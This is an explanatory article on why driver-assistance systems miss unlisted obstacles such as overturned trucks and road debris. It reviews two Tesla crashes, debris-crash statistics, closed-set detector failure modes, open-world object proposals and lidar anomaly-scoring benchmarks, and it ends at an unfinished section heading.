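# Obstacles outside object-detector classes: overturned trucks, road debris and the move to occupancy networks

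## Two crashes into overturned trucks, and how a car detects obstacles

A driver-assistance system steers, accelerates and brakes a car, and a human must supervise it at all times. SAE International, an engineering body, classes this as Level 2 on its scale of driving automation. The system needs software that finds obstacles in the car's sensor data, and the standard tool has long been a detector trained to report a fixed list of object types, such as cars, trucks, pedestrians and bicycles. Some objects on the road match nothing on the list or match an entry badly, and some driver-assistance crashes have involved such obstacles in plain view. Researchers and carmakers have tried software that scores how unfamiliar an object looks and software that marks the road surface on which the car can safely drive. The most recent remedy, the occupancy network, predicts which parts of the space around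 the car contain something solid, regardless of what it is.

The obstacle can be very large. In two crashes, one in Taiwan and one in California, it was a truck lying on its side.

### Taiwan, 1 June 2020

A delivery truck rolled over at 6:35 on a Monday morning at the 268.3-kilometre mark of Taiwan's National Highway 1, according to Taiwan News' *Video shows Tesla on autopilot slam into truck on Taiwan highway* (2020). The driver told the police that he had been following a car too closely and swerved when it slowed. The truck stopped across the two left-most lanes, and he got out and stood on the highway near the median to wait for a salvage vehicle. At 6:44 a white Tesla Model 3 came down the inside lane towards him. He jumped clear, and the car hit the roof of the truck's cargo box. According to The Drive's description of the video, the impact shifted the whole truck several feet.

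The exact time of the crash is uncertain, because International Business Times reports that the Chiayi County fire bureau was told of the collision at 6:40, before the 6:44 given for the impact. Either way, the truck had been lying there for several minutes in good visibility. Autoblog's *Watch a Model 3 drive straight into a flipped semi* (2020) describes a clear and sunny day. Taiwan News reports that there was a warning sign 100 metres behind the truck and that most drivers slowed down and changed lanes.

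Traffic cameras recorded a puff of smoke from the Tesla's tyres about two seconds before the impact. The driver said the car was travelling at 110 km/h, or about 31 metres a second, so the braking began at most about 60 metres from the truck. According to Taiwan News, the car hardly slowed. The driver told the police that he had braked himself at the last second, once he realised that the car was not going to react, though the smoke in the video doesn't show whether he or the software applied the brakes.

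He also said that he had switched on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system at the time, and had expected it to detect any obstacle and slow down or stop. The claim that Autopilot was on relies on his account. Autoblog, working from a rough translation of a report by Taiwan's Central News Agency, found only a mention of a "vehicle assist system", which could also have meant adaptive cruise control. Tesla had not commented when Fox News' *Tesla smashes into overturned truck while on Autopilot, report says* (2020) appeared that day. *Tesla on Autopilot Crashed into Flipped Truck on Taiwan Highway*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, also describes the car as "reportedly" on Autopilot. Neither driver was seriously injured, and breath tests found no alcohol in either. The police were still investigating the cause when these reports came out.

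### Fontana, California, 5 May 2021

Eleven months later, in a similar collision, a Model 3 struck an overturned Mack truck at about 2:40 a.m. on the 210 Freeway near Citrus Avenue in Fontana, some 50 miles east of Los Angeles. The California Highway Patrol said the truck had crashed and overturned five minutes earlier (KABC, *Fatal Tesla crash on 210 Freeway near Fontana prompts investigation*, 2021) and was blocking two lanes (NDTV). The Tesla's 35-year-old driver died at the scene. The car also hit the truck driver and a motorist who had stopped to help, and both went to hospital with major injuries. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal regulator for vehicle safety, opened a special crash investigation.

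On 13 May the highway patrol announced that its preliminary investigation had determined that Autopilot "was engaged" before the crash. A day later it took this back, saying it had made no final determination of the car's driving mode or of whether that mode had contributed to the crash. InsideEVs' *CHP Said Autopilot Was Engaged In Fatal Tesla Crash, Denied It Later* gives the dates, and the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla driver in fatal California crash had posted videos of himself* quotes both statements.

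The Wall Street Journal returned to the case in a July 2024 video, *The Hidden Autopilot Data That Reveals Why Teslas Crash*, which VoiceTube hosts with a transcript. The Journal had obtained footage and partial data from the car, and it reported that Autopilot was on. It also listed the crash among more than a thousand that Tesla had submitted to NHTSA since 2021, when the regulator ordered carmakers to report serious crashes involving systems like Autopilot. According to the Journal, Tesla replied that the driver had received 19 warnings to keep his hands on the wheel and that the car began braking before the impact. Autopilot issues such warnings while it is steering, so Tesla's account implies that the driver had used it on that trip. This evidence makes it likely that the system was on, though the highway patrol never confirmed it in 2021. If the car did start to brake, its software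 had detected something in the road, but too late to prevent the crash. Experts who reviewed the footage for the Journal suspected that the system had never been trained on pictures of an overturned double trailer.

The Journal pieced together 222 of the crashes that Tesla had submitted. In 31 of them, a car on Autopilot failed to stop or yield for an obstacle in front of it, and these crashes accounted for the most serious injuries and deaths in the set. The 31 obstacles were not all unusual objects, since one was a stopped police car.

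### From camera image to brakes

In 2021 the Los Angeles Times described Autopilot as able to keep a car centred in its lane and a safe distance behind the vehicle ahead. Tesla's website told owners that it was for a "fully attentive driver" with hands on the wheel, ready to take over at any moment. The driver in Taiwan said he had assumed otherwise. Tesla has since withdrawn the Autopilot package. As of September 2026, its customers can subscribe only to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which handles far more of the driving but is still a Level 2 system that requires the driver to stay attentive and ready to take over.

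Carmakers draw on three main sensors to find obstacles:

- A camera records colour, texture and shape in fine detail, but a single image contains no direct measurement of distance. Software has to infer it.
- Radar sends out radio waves and times their echoes. It measures distance and relative speed well, in darkness and rain too, but gives only a coarse idea of an object's outline.
- Lidar does the same with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points, each with a position in three dimensions.

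Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) write in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* that lidar has a longer range than camera-based depth estimation, is less sensitive to lighting and gives more precise three-dimensional information. Lidar also costs more. Tesla has never used it in its production cars. At the time of the Fontana crash, its system used cameras, radar and short-range sonar.

A series of programs connects the sensor to the brakes. The classic version has four stages, each of which uses the output of the one before it.

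The detector, which comes first, is a neural network that takes in a camera image, a lidar cloud, or both, and outputs a list of objects. Each entry has a bounding box, which is the rectangle that just encloses the object in the image or the three-dimensional box that encloses it in space. Each entry also has a class, which is one of the object types the detector was trained to report, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. For example, an entry might be a truck with a score of 0.93 and a box 220 pixels wide and 180 high, somewhat left of centre. The software discards entries whose score falls below a threshold, because otherwise the list would include many objects that are not there. Some systems also use segmentation, where the network assigns a class to every pixel or lidar point and draws no boxes.

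Next, the tracker links the boxes from one image to those in the next. If a box labelled "truck" appears in nearly the same place in ten consecutive images, the tracker treats all ten as one truck and uses the changes in position and size to work out how fast the gap is closing. It also discounts a box that appears in only one image, since that is probably a mistake, and keeps tracking a truck that is missed in a single image, since the truck is probably still there.

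The planner then chooses a path and a speed based on the tracked objects, the lane markings and the driver's set speed. Finally, a controller turns the plan into steering angle, motor power and brake pressure. Many cars also have automatic emergency braking, a separate function that brakes hard when a collision is seconds away, even when driver assistance is off.

Production systems differ from this outline, and some newer ones replace most of the chain with an end-to-end driving network, a single trained network that turns sensor input into a driving path or controls. The outline is still the easiest way to see the effect of missing an object. If the detector puts no box around an object, the tracker has nothing to follow, and the planner computes a path as though the lane were empty. Only another sensor or the human driver can then make up for the miss, however good the planner and brakes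 are.

A detector learns its classes from recorded images that people have labelled. Annotators draw a box around each object and choose its type from a menu, and engineers then train the network to reproduce those labels. John Bernal, who joined Tesla as a data annotation specialist in August 2020, told the Journal that he labelled images to teach the system what a car, pedestrian, animal, lane line or red light was. The car does not learn new classes while driving. An expert in the same video points out that these systems learn only when the company decides to retrain them.

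### Three kinds of unlisted object

A closed-set detector can report only the classes on its list. An unlisted object is an obstacle that belongs to none of those classes, or that belongs to one but looks unlike the examples the detector learned from. The term covers three different situations.

"Truck" is on every class list, but an overturned truck is in an unfamiliar pose. Annotators may have drawn boxes around a great many trucks, nearly all standing on their wheels. Seen from behind, a truck on its side can show its roof or underbody where the rear doors should be. There is no sharp line between familiar and unfamiliar views. In two fatal Florida crashes, in 2016 and 2019, cars on Autopilot drove under tractor-trailers crossing the road. Those trucks were upright, but a highway driver seldom meets one broadside.

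A metal ramp, a mattress or a ladder in the lane belongs to none of the detector's classes. Adding classes helps only to a point. Nekrasov and colleagues observe that a separate label for each distinct object is impractical because the things that end up on roads vary so widely. The makers of driving datasets therefore tend to group them under a label such as "other object" and then leave that label out of the benchmarks, so a detector can score very well without being tested on them.

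Thin or hanging objects, such as a chain across an entrance, a sagging wire or a pipe sticking out from the back of a lorry, may also be missing from the detector's list of classes. They are also harder for the sensors to pick up, because they cover few pixels and reflect few laser pulses, and they may not touch the ground where the software expects an obstacle to stand. Even tests of unexpected objects tend to leave them out. Nekrasov and colleagues exclude any object with fewer than five lidar points from their scoring, so that the test covers only things the sensor could reasonably have picked up.

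The distinction matters for judging remedies, since one that works for a mattress may do little for a wire. It also matters for reading the research, because most test collections concentrate on object types that are on no list. Nekrasov and colleagues drove around for several hours looking for objects on public roads and found, among other things, a bucket on a highway. That search supplied only two of their 70 recordings of unexpected objects. For the other 68, they placed items such as a computer monitor on quiet roads, with spotters at both ends to warn of traffic. They state that they do not consider unusual situations such as vehicle collisions, which presumably excludes overturned trucks.

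The Taiwan crash does not fit entirely into the first category either. The truck driver was standing in the road, about 30 metres in front of his vehicle by The Drive's estimate, and the Tesla did not slow for him. "Pedestrian" is a standard detector class, so if Autopilot was on, the truck's unusual orientation cannot fully explain what went wrong.

### How common road debris is

Smaller obstacles in the lane are more common than overturned trucks, which are rare. The most detailed US estimate comes from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The Prevalence of Motor Vehicle Crashes Involving Road Debris, United States, 2011-2014* (2016). The estimate is that debris was a factor in an average of 50,658 police-reported crashes a year, with 9,805 injuries and 125 deaths. The 95% confidence intervals are 42,066 to 59,250 crashes and 104 to 144 deaths. Nekrasov and colleagues still relied on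 these figures in 2025.

These figures are estimates because the national crash databases do not record debris reliably. In the full report, Tefft (2016) started with a smaller federal sample of 18,996 crashes that investigators had described in writing. Tefft searched the coded data for crashes that might have involved debris, found 132, and confirmed 92 by reading the descriptions. Tefft then used the confirmed share for each type of crash to scale down the much larger number of possible cases in the national data. The intervals are wide partly because the headline figure depends on a close reading of only 132 cases.

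About two-thirds of the crashes involved something that had come off a vehicle, most often wheels and tyres, but also detached trailers and cargo such as a sofa or a refrigerator. Most of the rest involved fallen trees or branches, and some in one district of the sample involved rocks or boulders. Few of these objects would have their own class in a driving dataset. A third of debris crashes happened on Interstate highways, where people use driver assistance most readily, compared with 8% of other crashes.

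Debris played a part in fewer than one in a hundred of the roughly 30,000 fatal crashes on US roads each year in that period. Debris crashes were also about half as likely as others to injure or kill anyone. The deadliest were those that followed an attempt to avoid an object, with 5.9 deaths per 1,000 crashes, compared with 2.2 when the vehicle struck something in its lane. Nearly 37% of all deaths in debris crashes resulted from swerving. These rates leave out drivers who swerved and hit nothing, so they do not prove that it is safer to drive straight on. But they do mean that an automated system needs to do more than raise an alarm; it must also determine roughly what is in front of it and how much room there is to either side.

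These figures cover human driving, almost entirely from before Tesla released Autopilot in October 2015. They show roughly how often encounters with debris lead to crashes, but don't measure how often driver assistance fails to detect debris. Tefft also excluded animals, work zones and debris from a recent earlier crash, so the count would not include crashes like those in Taiwan and Fontana, where a car hit a truck that had overturned a few minutes earlier.

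## Why a detector with a fixed list of classes can miss a large object

An overturned truck covers thousands of pixels in a camera image, so a detector that misses the truck has enough data. The error occurs later, when the software turns those pixels into a list of objects.

### From candidate regions to an empty list

The detector first picks out candidate regions, which are rectangles that might contain an object. Some detectors start from a dense grid of preset boxes, and others use a small network to propose regions. Either way, one image can yield thousands of candidates, and nearly all of them contain only road, sky or wall.

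The network then gives each region a score for every class on its list. *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* (Dhamija et al., 2020) sorts detectors by how they calculate these scores. Faster R-CNN, a widely used design, adds a background class and makes all the scores for a region sum to 1. RetinaNet scores each class independently, so every score can be low at once. Detectors in the YOLO family also calculate an "objectness" score, which is meant to measure whether the region contains any listed object.

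Next, the software discards every region whose class scores all fall below a threshold. Engineers usually choose the threshold that gives the best results on test images of the listed classes, according to *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a study of how detectors handle objects outside their training. Unlisted objects don't affect that choice. These detectors judge each class score on its own and ignore the background score at this step because, as Dhamija and colleagues note, background tends to outscore the correct class even when the region contains a listed object.

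Several overlapping regions usually fit the same car, so the software also removes duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes any other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. The tracker then treats an object as real only after its box has appeared in several images. Some newer detectors don't need the grid or duplicate removal, but they still score each candidate against a fixed list of classes plus "no object".

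Suppose a detector has ten classes and a score threshold of 0.3, and one of its candidate regions closely fits an overturned truck. The wheels, doors and tail lights are not where they were in the training images, so each class scores only 0.05, and background gets the remaining 0.5. Every class is below the threshold, so the software discards the region. The tracker gets no box, and the planner gets an empty list, as it would on a clear road. The ten class scores add up to 0.5, which amounts to even odds that the region contains something on the list, but the planner never receives that number because the software doesn't add the scores.

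With a threshold of 0.04, the software would report this truck, but it would also report many shadows, road signs and patches of tarmac, because it applies the same threshold to thousands of regions in every image. Braking for all of those would also be dangerous.

Scores also vary from one image to the next. If the truck reaches the threshold in one image out of four, a tracker that requires three in a row may not confirm it until the car is very close. Tesla described a similar problem after the 2019 Florida crash with a crossing tractor-trailer. According to a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), quoted in DSHR's Blog (2023), Tesla said that the vision system "did not consistently detect and track the truck as an object or threat". The word "consistently" suggests that the system did detect the truck in some images.

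### What training does with unlabelled objects

During training, software compares each candidate region with the boxes that annotators drew. A region that closely overlaps a labelled truck counts as a truck. A region that overlaps no labelled box counts as background, and training adjusts the network to give it a low score for every class. This rule treats an unlabelled mattress the same way as empty road, so each training image that contains one trains the network to ignore mattresses. *Learning to Detect Every Thing in an Open World* points out that networks therefore learn not to detect objects that are plainly visible but have no label.

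A detector learns to ignore objects that appear as background in its training images, but it has not learned either to report or to ignore an object that never appears in them. Its scores for such an object depend on how much the object's shapes and textures happen to resemble those of a listed class, and nobody can work them out beforehand. *Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection* (2021) criticises earlier tests for mixing the two kinds of object. A detector can pass such a test by ignoring things it has already seen as background, which is little evidence of how it will respond to something new.

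Dhamija and colleagues call unfamiliar views of listed objects, such as a truck on its side, "unknown knowns" and mostly leave them out of their study. Annotators who came across an overturned truck would probably still label it as a truck, so training is unlikely to have taught a detector to ignore overturned trucks. More likely, the training data contained very few of them, and the detector's score for "truck" could be high or low. Being treated as background is more likely to be a problem for loose cargo and other debris.

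### A miss and a wrong label

A detector sometimes gives an unfamiliar object a high score for a class it does not belong to. Dhamija and colleagues tested detectors trained on the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Elephants are not one of those classes, and Faster R-CNN labelled an elephant as a cow with a score of 0.96. RetinaNet's example also includes a false cow, with a score of 0.77. In another example, a detector labelled plain background as a train with a score of 0.86. *Expanding Low Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection* (2022) shows Faster R-CNN confidently labelling a zebra as a horse.

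A car can often still respond safely when its detector assigns the wrong class. If the detector labels an overturned truck as a bus, the planner still receives a box in the lane and can brake. The wrong class does harm when other software relies on it, for example to estimate distance from the object's usual size or to predict that it will drive off. If the detector misses the truck entirely, the planner has nothing to respond to.

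In the early research, Dhamija and colleagues wanted detectors to reject everything outside their list of classes, which would suit a program that counts cattle. They report YOLO's high objectness scores for many unknown objects as a flaw, but these scores would be an advantage in an obstacle detector. A detector can therefore score well on this kind of open-set test, where the images include objects from outside the training classes, by reliably ignoring unlisted objects.

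### Experiments on finding unlisted objects

In *Learning Open-World Object Proposals without Learning to Classify*, Kim, Lin and colleagues (2021) tried to find objects outside the training classes and measured how much the usual training hinders this. They trained detectors on boxes for 20 of the 80 labelled classes in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and tested them on the other 60. They measured average recall, which is the share of real objects that a system finds, averaged over a range of requirements for how closely a box must fit the object.

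Their Object Localization Network (OLN) predicts how well each region is centred on an object and how closely the box overlaps it, instead of learning to separate objects from background. The final score is the square root of the product of the two, so a region with 0.9 for centring and 0.4 for overlap gets 0.6. The first stage learns these scores only from regions that overlap a labelled box to some degree, so training never penalises the network for detecting an unlabelled object elsewhere in the picture.

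The table shows the average recall, in per cent, that Kim and colleagues measured on the 60 unseen classes with each method limited to 10, 100 or 1,000 boxes per image.

| Method | 10 boxes | 100 boxes | 1,000 boxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MCG, an older method that does not learn from labelled classes | 10.4 | 24.9 | 43.8 |
| Faster R-CNN, usual training | 11.7 | 25.5 | 42.2 |
| Faster R-CNN, unseen objects not used as background | 13.3 | 28.7 | 44.3 |
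| OLN | 17.7 | 32.7 | 45.1 |

At 100 boxes, Faster R-CNN gained 3.2 percentage points when the researchers stopped treating the unseen objects as background. This gain shows fairly directly how much the background rule lowers performance. The change isn't a practical remedy, because the researchers had to know where all the unseen objects were. OLN did even better without that knowledge.

With 1,000 boxes, the four methods are within three points of each other, but with 10 boxes, OLN finds one and a half times as many unseen objects as the ordinary Faster R-CNN. So the ordinary detector draws boxes around many of the unseen objects but ranks them so low that they rarely make a short list. A car's detector has to work with a short list, because its threshold discards nearly all the boxes. The older method is close to Faster R-CNN in every column, so the ordinary training helped very little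 on unseen classes.

*Open World Instance Segmentation* (2022) illustrates the same effect. In a set of example images with 20 labelled objects, the trained detector Mask R-CNN found 5 with its top 100 proposals per image. A network that had learned to group pixels into objects found 14. The examples are meant to showcase the method, so the ratio probably overstates its advantage.

OLN did not remove the bias entirely. *Tunable Hybrid Proposal Networks for the Open World* (2022) argues that OLN still learns what an object looks like only from the labelled classes, so it may favour things that resemble them. In *Improving Open-World Object Localization by Discovering Background*, Singh, Jones and colleagues (2025) first identify which regions really are background, then train the network to find nothing in those regions only. Another common approach is to give promising unlabelled regions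 a pseudo-label, a training label that software computes without human annotation. *Detecting Unknown Objects via Energy-based Separation for Open World Object Detection* (2026) does this but filters out doubtful regions before they become examples of the class "unknown".

The newest results are better, but the size of the improvement depends on the measure. *NEST* (2026) describes a detector that, on one benchmark, recalls 1.8 to 4.0 times as many unknown objects as two earlier detectors, RandBox and OrthogonalDet. Much of that gain comes from drawing more boxes. Recall does not count false alarms, so a detector that covered the image with a dense grid of boxes labelled "unknown" would find almost everything, as *NEST* points out. When all three detectors make the same number of unknown predictions per image, the new one still recalls 1.2 to 1.6 times as many unknown objects as the other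 two.

Researchers settle for recall because the test images are not fully labelled. If nobody has labelled a traffic cone, any measure that includes precision counts finding it as a false alarm. *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) gives this example and introduces COCO-Open, a revised test set with over four times as many labels for unknown objects as the collection it builds on. *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection* (2022) raises an earlier and more awkward objection by asking what counts as an object, and whether a car's tyres do. The question is easier to answer on a road than in a photograph, because a tyre lying in the lane needs its own box and one on a passing car does not.

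Most of these experiments use everyday photographs, and none measures whether a detector finds an obstacle early enough for the car to stop. They show that closed-set training makes detectors worse at finding unlisted objects, but not how likely a particular car is to miss a particular truck.

### Testing the explanation on Taiwan and Fontana

The crashes in Taiwan and Fontana are examples of this failure only if driver assistance was on and its software failed to register the truck in time because the truck looked unfamiliar. For the crashes to also support the case for occupancy networks, a system without classes must have been able to stop.

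Driver assistance was probably on in both cars. The only evidence for this in the Taiwan crash is the word of the driver, who had a reason to blame the car after hitting a truck. The evidence for Fontana comes from the Wall Street Journal's data and Tesla's statement about the hands-on-wheel warnings.

Neither car responded in time, but one or both may still have detected something. At a hard deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 110 km/h needs about 58 metres to stop. The Taiwan car's tyres began to smoke at most about 60 metres from the truck, so full braking from that point might just have prevented the crash. If the driver did the braking, as he said, there is no sign that the software had registered the truck at all. Tesla maintains that the Fontana car itself started to brake, so its detection may only have been late. In that case, the worked example, in which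 the list stays empty throughout, would not describe the whole event.

Late detection was common in other Autopilot crashes. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022) covers 16 crashes into emergency and road-maintenance vehicles on highways. Collision warnings sounded immediately before impact in most of them, and automatic emergency braking intervened in about half. In the crashes with available video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds.

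The evidence that unfamiliar appearance was the cause is weaker than the publicity around the Fontana crash suggests. It consists mainly of an expert's remark in the Journal's video about missing pictures of an overturned double trailer. The expert offered this as an example of what tends to go wrong with such systems, and added that the truck's lights were in unusual positions. The transcript on VoiceTube does not name the expert. Missy Cummings, who studies how people interact with machines and has advised NHTSA on safety, appears elsewhere in the video. George Mason University's *Missy Cumings quotes to Wall Street Journal* (2024) confirms that the newspaper quoted her, but doesn't attribute this remark to her.

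Whoever the expert was, they were making an inference from video and partial data, which could show what the truck looked like and how the car behaved but not how many overturned trailers were in Tesla's training images. Only Tesla knows that number. There is no comparable expert analysis of the Taiwan case.

In a 2020 report on four Tesla crashes, the NTSB warned that collision avoidance systems had trouble with vehicle shapes and objects they were not designed to detect. The Los Angeles Times' *A Tesla mystery* (2021), which quotes the report, describes a 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a concrete abutment. The NTSB concluded that Tesla had not designed the system to avoid obstacles of that kind. In the 2020 report, the NTSB also said that collision avoidance systems had not been designed or tested to work consistently above 50 mph, whatever the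 obstacle.

Teslas on Autopilot also repeatedly hit upright vehicles. The 16 crashes in NHTSA's review involved police cars, fire engines and similar vehicles. In another of the NTSB's cases, a Tesla in Culver City hit the back of a parked fire engine at 30.9 mph after speeding up from 21 mph. "Car" and "truck" are on every class list, although emergency vehicles are not entirely ordinary examples because they can be parked at odd angles with their lights flashing. A system that often failed to stop for upright vehicles could have hit the two overturned trucks for the same reason, though in Taiwan it would also have had to fail to detect a man standing in the road.

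### Other explanations

Both cars had radar, but carmakers tended to discount radar echoes from stationary objects because braking for all of them would cause too many false stops (Gizmodo Australia, 2020).

Darkness may have contributed to the Fontana crash, which happened in the middle of the night with the truck's lights in odd places. It cannot explain the Taiwan crash, which happened on a bright day. Gizmodo Australia suggests that cameras have difficulty making out a large, light-coloured, stationary object in those conditions. Darkness could have caused one crash and bright light the other, but no single lighting condition explains both.

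The cameras may also have given conflicting information. The Journal obtained raw data from another Autopilot crash near Los Angeles in 2021, in which a Tesla hit a crashed pickup truck at full speed. According to the transcript on VoiceTube, one camera saw the pickup when it came into view and another did not, and the car failed to recognise it even as it got closer. John Bernal, a former Tesla annotator, said he often noticed badly calibrated cameras while labelling. An object could look correctly placed in one camera and be six feet too near or too far in another. Tesla dismissed Bernal in 2022 after he posted videos of Autopilot failures, so he is not a neutral witness, though the raw data came from a separate source. The crashed pickup may also have looked unusual, but adding more pictures of overturned trucks to the training set would not fix conflicts between cameras.

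The software may also have registered the truck but braked too little. According to Tesla's manuals, its emergency braking worked from 3 to 90 mph but was meant to reduce the severity of an impact, not to avoid one. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety gave several Tesla models its top grade for collision avoidance after tests at only 12 and 25 mph. Cummings told the Los Angeles Times she suspected that Autopilot switched emergency braking off in some situations to avoid braking for phantom objects, though she had not seen the code. NHTSA later found that emergency braking intervened in about half of the 16 crashes, so Autopilot did not always switch it off, but the braking may have come too late to help much.

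Driver inattention also contributes to collisions with obstacles. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) identifies 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla, allegedly on Autopilot, struck something in its path. Investigators could determine how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard in 109 of them. It would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 cases, including 19 in which it would have been visible for more than ten. In 82% of the 135 crashes where investigators could reconstruct the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Inattention explains why drivers didn't intervene in time but not why the car itself failed to avoid the obstacle, and the agency's account of these crashes includes both failures.

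### Would a system without classes have stopped?

Even if the car had detected the truck, it might not have braked or alerted the driver. In a 2019 crash in Florida, the subject of the lawsuit *Benavides v. Tesla*, the car correctly detected that it was heading off the edge of the drivable space, according to Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026). Software can do this without identifying the type of object ahead. Yet Autopilot gave no alert, emergency braking did not activate, and the car ran into a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The driver had his foot on the accelerator, which may explain the lack of braking but hardly explains the lack of an alert. Cummings, who testified for the plaintiffs, said she did not know why the car would fail to respond to such an obvious danger.

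The trucks in Taiwan and Fontana were far larger than most debris, so they would have been large targets for a class-agnostic system, one whose output does not depend on the type of object. In Taiwan, such a system would also have had daylight and several hundred metres of highway, so it would plausibly have had a better chance than a detector with a fixed list of classes. Fontana is harder to judge because nobody has published how far away the truck became visible to the cameras.

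### What the missing logs would settle

Tesla says it gives drivers hundreds of data points from their cars, timed to the millisecond. According to the Journal's video, those data don't include Autopilot's exact decisions, which must be extracted from the car's internal computer. The widow of the driver killed in Fontana still had not received the data from his car in July 2024, more than a year after her lawyers asked for them. Tesla said it was gathering them.

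According to Carscoops' summary of the Journal's written investigation, the public crash reports omit details such as the narrative of the crash. Tesla treats these details as confidential business information, and NHTSA cites its duty to protect personal privacy. Carscoops adds that the written investigation did not go as far as blaming the crashes on Tesla's use of cameras, although the video is much more critical of the cameras.

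A full log of either crash could show any of several things:

- No region around the truck ever scored above the threshold. This would be the failure in the worked example, and a system without classes could correct it.
- The detector produced a box in some images or from one camera, and the tracker dropped it. Removing the class list might help by making the detections steadier, but only if the cameras agreed on where the truck was.
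- The tracker followed the truck, and the planner treated it as harmless or outside the car's path. The fault would then lie in the decision to brake.
- The planner ordered the car to brake, too late or too gently. Earlier detection would help if the order was late because the detection was late. If other software held the brakes back, it would not.

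## Detecting that something is unfamiliar, or naming it from a text prompt

One remedy keeps the network's existing classes, such as cars, trucks and pedestrians, and adds a check for anything that does not fit them. A further calculation on the network's outputs gives each pixel or lidar point an anomaly score, which measures how unfamiliar it is to the network. Software then flags every pixel or point that scores above a chosen threshold as out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the network's training data.

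Researchers often compute these scores from segmentation networks, because those networks have a "road" class. Empty tarmac gets a high score for "road", while a mattress should get a low score for every class. A bounding-box detector would count both as background.

### How to calculate an anomaly score

For each pixel or point x, the network outputs one number per class, called a logit and written fₖ(x) for class k. A higher logit means more evidence for that class. The network normally converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and this step discards information. With two classes, logits of 11 and 8 become 95% and 5%. Logits of 3 and 0 give the same percentages, although the evidence is much weaker. The maximum-logit score uses the largest logit directly:

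A(x) = −maxₖ fₖ(x)

The minus sign makes the score high when even the best-fitting class fits badly. In the example, the scores are −11 and −3, so the second point looks more unfamiliar.

A deep ensemble consists of several networks that start from different random values and learn from the same data. They tend to agree about familiar things, because training pushed them all towards the same answer, but nothing forces them to agree about an object that none of them has seen. A common measure of their disagreement relies on entropy, which is high when a network spreads its probabilities evenly over the classes:

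H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

A(x) = H(average prediction) − average of the networks' own H

Suppose one network gives a point a 99% probability of being a vehicle and another gives it a 99% probability of being a pedestrian. Each prediction has an entropy of about 0.056, but their average is an even split with an entropy of 0.693. The anomaly score is the difference, about 0.64. If both networks give "vehicle" a 99% probability, the score is zero, even if the object is a sofa. Monte Carlo dropout avoids training several networks by running one network many times with random parts switched off.

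The "rejected by all" score (RbA) suits newer segmentation networks, which predict a set of regions and a class for each region. Lₖ(x) is the total evidence for class k from all the regions that cover the point, and the function σ limits how much any single class can contribute:

A(x) = −Σₖ σ(Lₖ(x))

The score is highest at points that match no class. Since the sum includes "road", such a point should look like neither a listed object nor empty road.

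### From photographs to lidar

Researchers first tested these scores on photographs. Lost and Found (2016) shows 42 types of object placed on five streets. Fishyscapes (2019) reused some of those images and added about a thousand street scenes with artificially inserted objects. SegmentMeIfYouCan (2021) combined 110 images from the web with 412 images of obstacles placed on nine streets.

Nekrasov and colleagues, who adapted several image methods for their lidar dataset, Spotting the Unexpected (STU), report that anomaly scores work much better on these photographs than on lidar data. RbA was among the strongest methods on images. The simple maximum logit does better than a deep ensemble on images, but the ensemble did better on lidar. Lidar does give the position of each flagged point, whereas a photograph contains no measured distances, so a high-scoring patch of pixels could be a box 40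 metres away or a stain on the road 15 metres away.

STU's recording vehicle carried eight cameras and a 128-beam lidar, and drove no faster than 50 km/h in the staged recordings. Annotators marked each lidar point as an anomaly, as something expected on the road, or as unlabelled. The team kept 51 of the 70 recordings as a hidden test set and released the other 19 for validating methods during development. A typical anomalous object is less than a metre high and averages fewer than 50 lidar points.

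The lidar in STU detected some objects as far as 150 metres away, but the scoring covers only the nearest 50 metres because SemanticKITTI, the main training dataset, has no labels beyond that distance. A car braking hard from 110 km/h needs more than 50 metres to stop, so even a perfect result on STU would not show that a method works at highway speed.

### What the best baseline would do in one scan

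Nekrasov and colleagues tested five baselines, all built on the same segmentation network. The best was an ensemble of three networks. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous point scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, was 86.74%, compared with 50% for guessing. Its average precision, which summarises the share of flagged points that are anomalous as the threshold falls to catch more anomalies, was only 5.17%. At the threshold that catches 95% of anomalous points, it also flagged 58.05% of ordinary ones.

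These figures are compatible because anomalous points are so rare. An STU scan has around 100,000 points, of which a few dozen are anomalous. In a scan with 30 anomalous points and 99,970 ordinary ones, an AUROC of 86.74% means that, on average, an anomalous point scores higher than about 86,700 of the ordinary points and lower than the other 13,300. A threshold low enough to catch 28 or 29 of the anomalous points also flags about 58,000 ordinary ones, so only about one flagged point in 2,000 is anomalous.

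Random scores would have an average precision of about 0.03% in this scan, so the ensemble does better than chance. A car also doesn't need to detect 95% of an object's points, since a small cluster might be enough to justify slowing down. Software could therefore use a stricter threshold and look for clusters.

The object-level results are closer to what a car needs, but they are also poor. The ensemble found 16.75% of the objects. An object counts as found only if the points it shares with the flagged region make up more than half of the points in their union. Flagging only one end of a plank therefore counts as a miss, although it might be enough for a driver or a planner.

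### A chair that looked like a vehicle

In one STU recording, a chair stands on the road. The segmentation network labelled it "other-vehicle" with high certainty, as measured by the maximum logit, so the anomaly score was too low to raise an alarm. Nekrasov and colleagues report that networks commonly label large anomalous objects as pedestrians or vehicles. A chair-sized cluster of points in the middle of a road is usually a road user, and they suggest that such familiar surroundings contribute to the error.

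The benchmark counts this as a failure, but a planner that received "vehicle" would still have a reason to brake. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows a more worrying error, in which a network without an anomaly alarm labels an armchair as "road". A planner that relied on that label would treat the armchair as drivable surface.

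Both errors show a weakness of anomaly scores calculated from a network's own outputs. When the network assigns the wrong class with high confidence, the anomaly score is wrong too.

### Training on artificial obstacles

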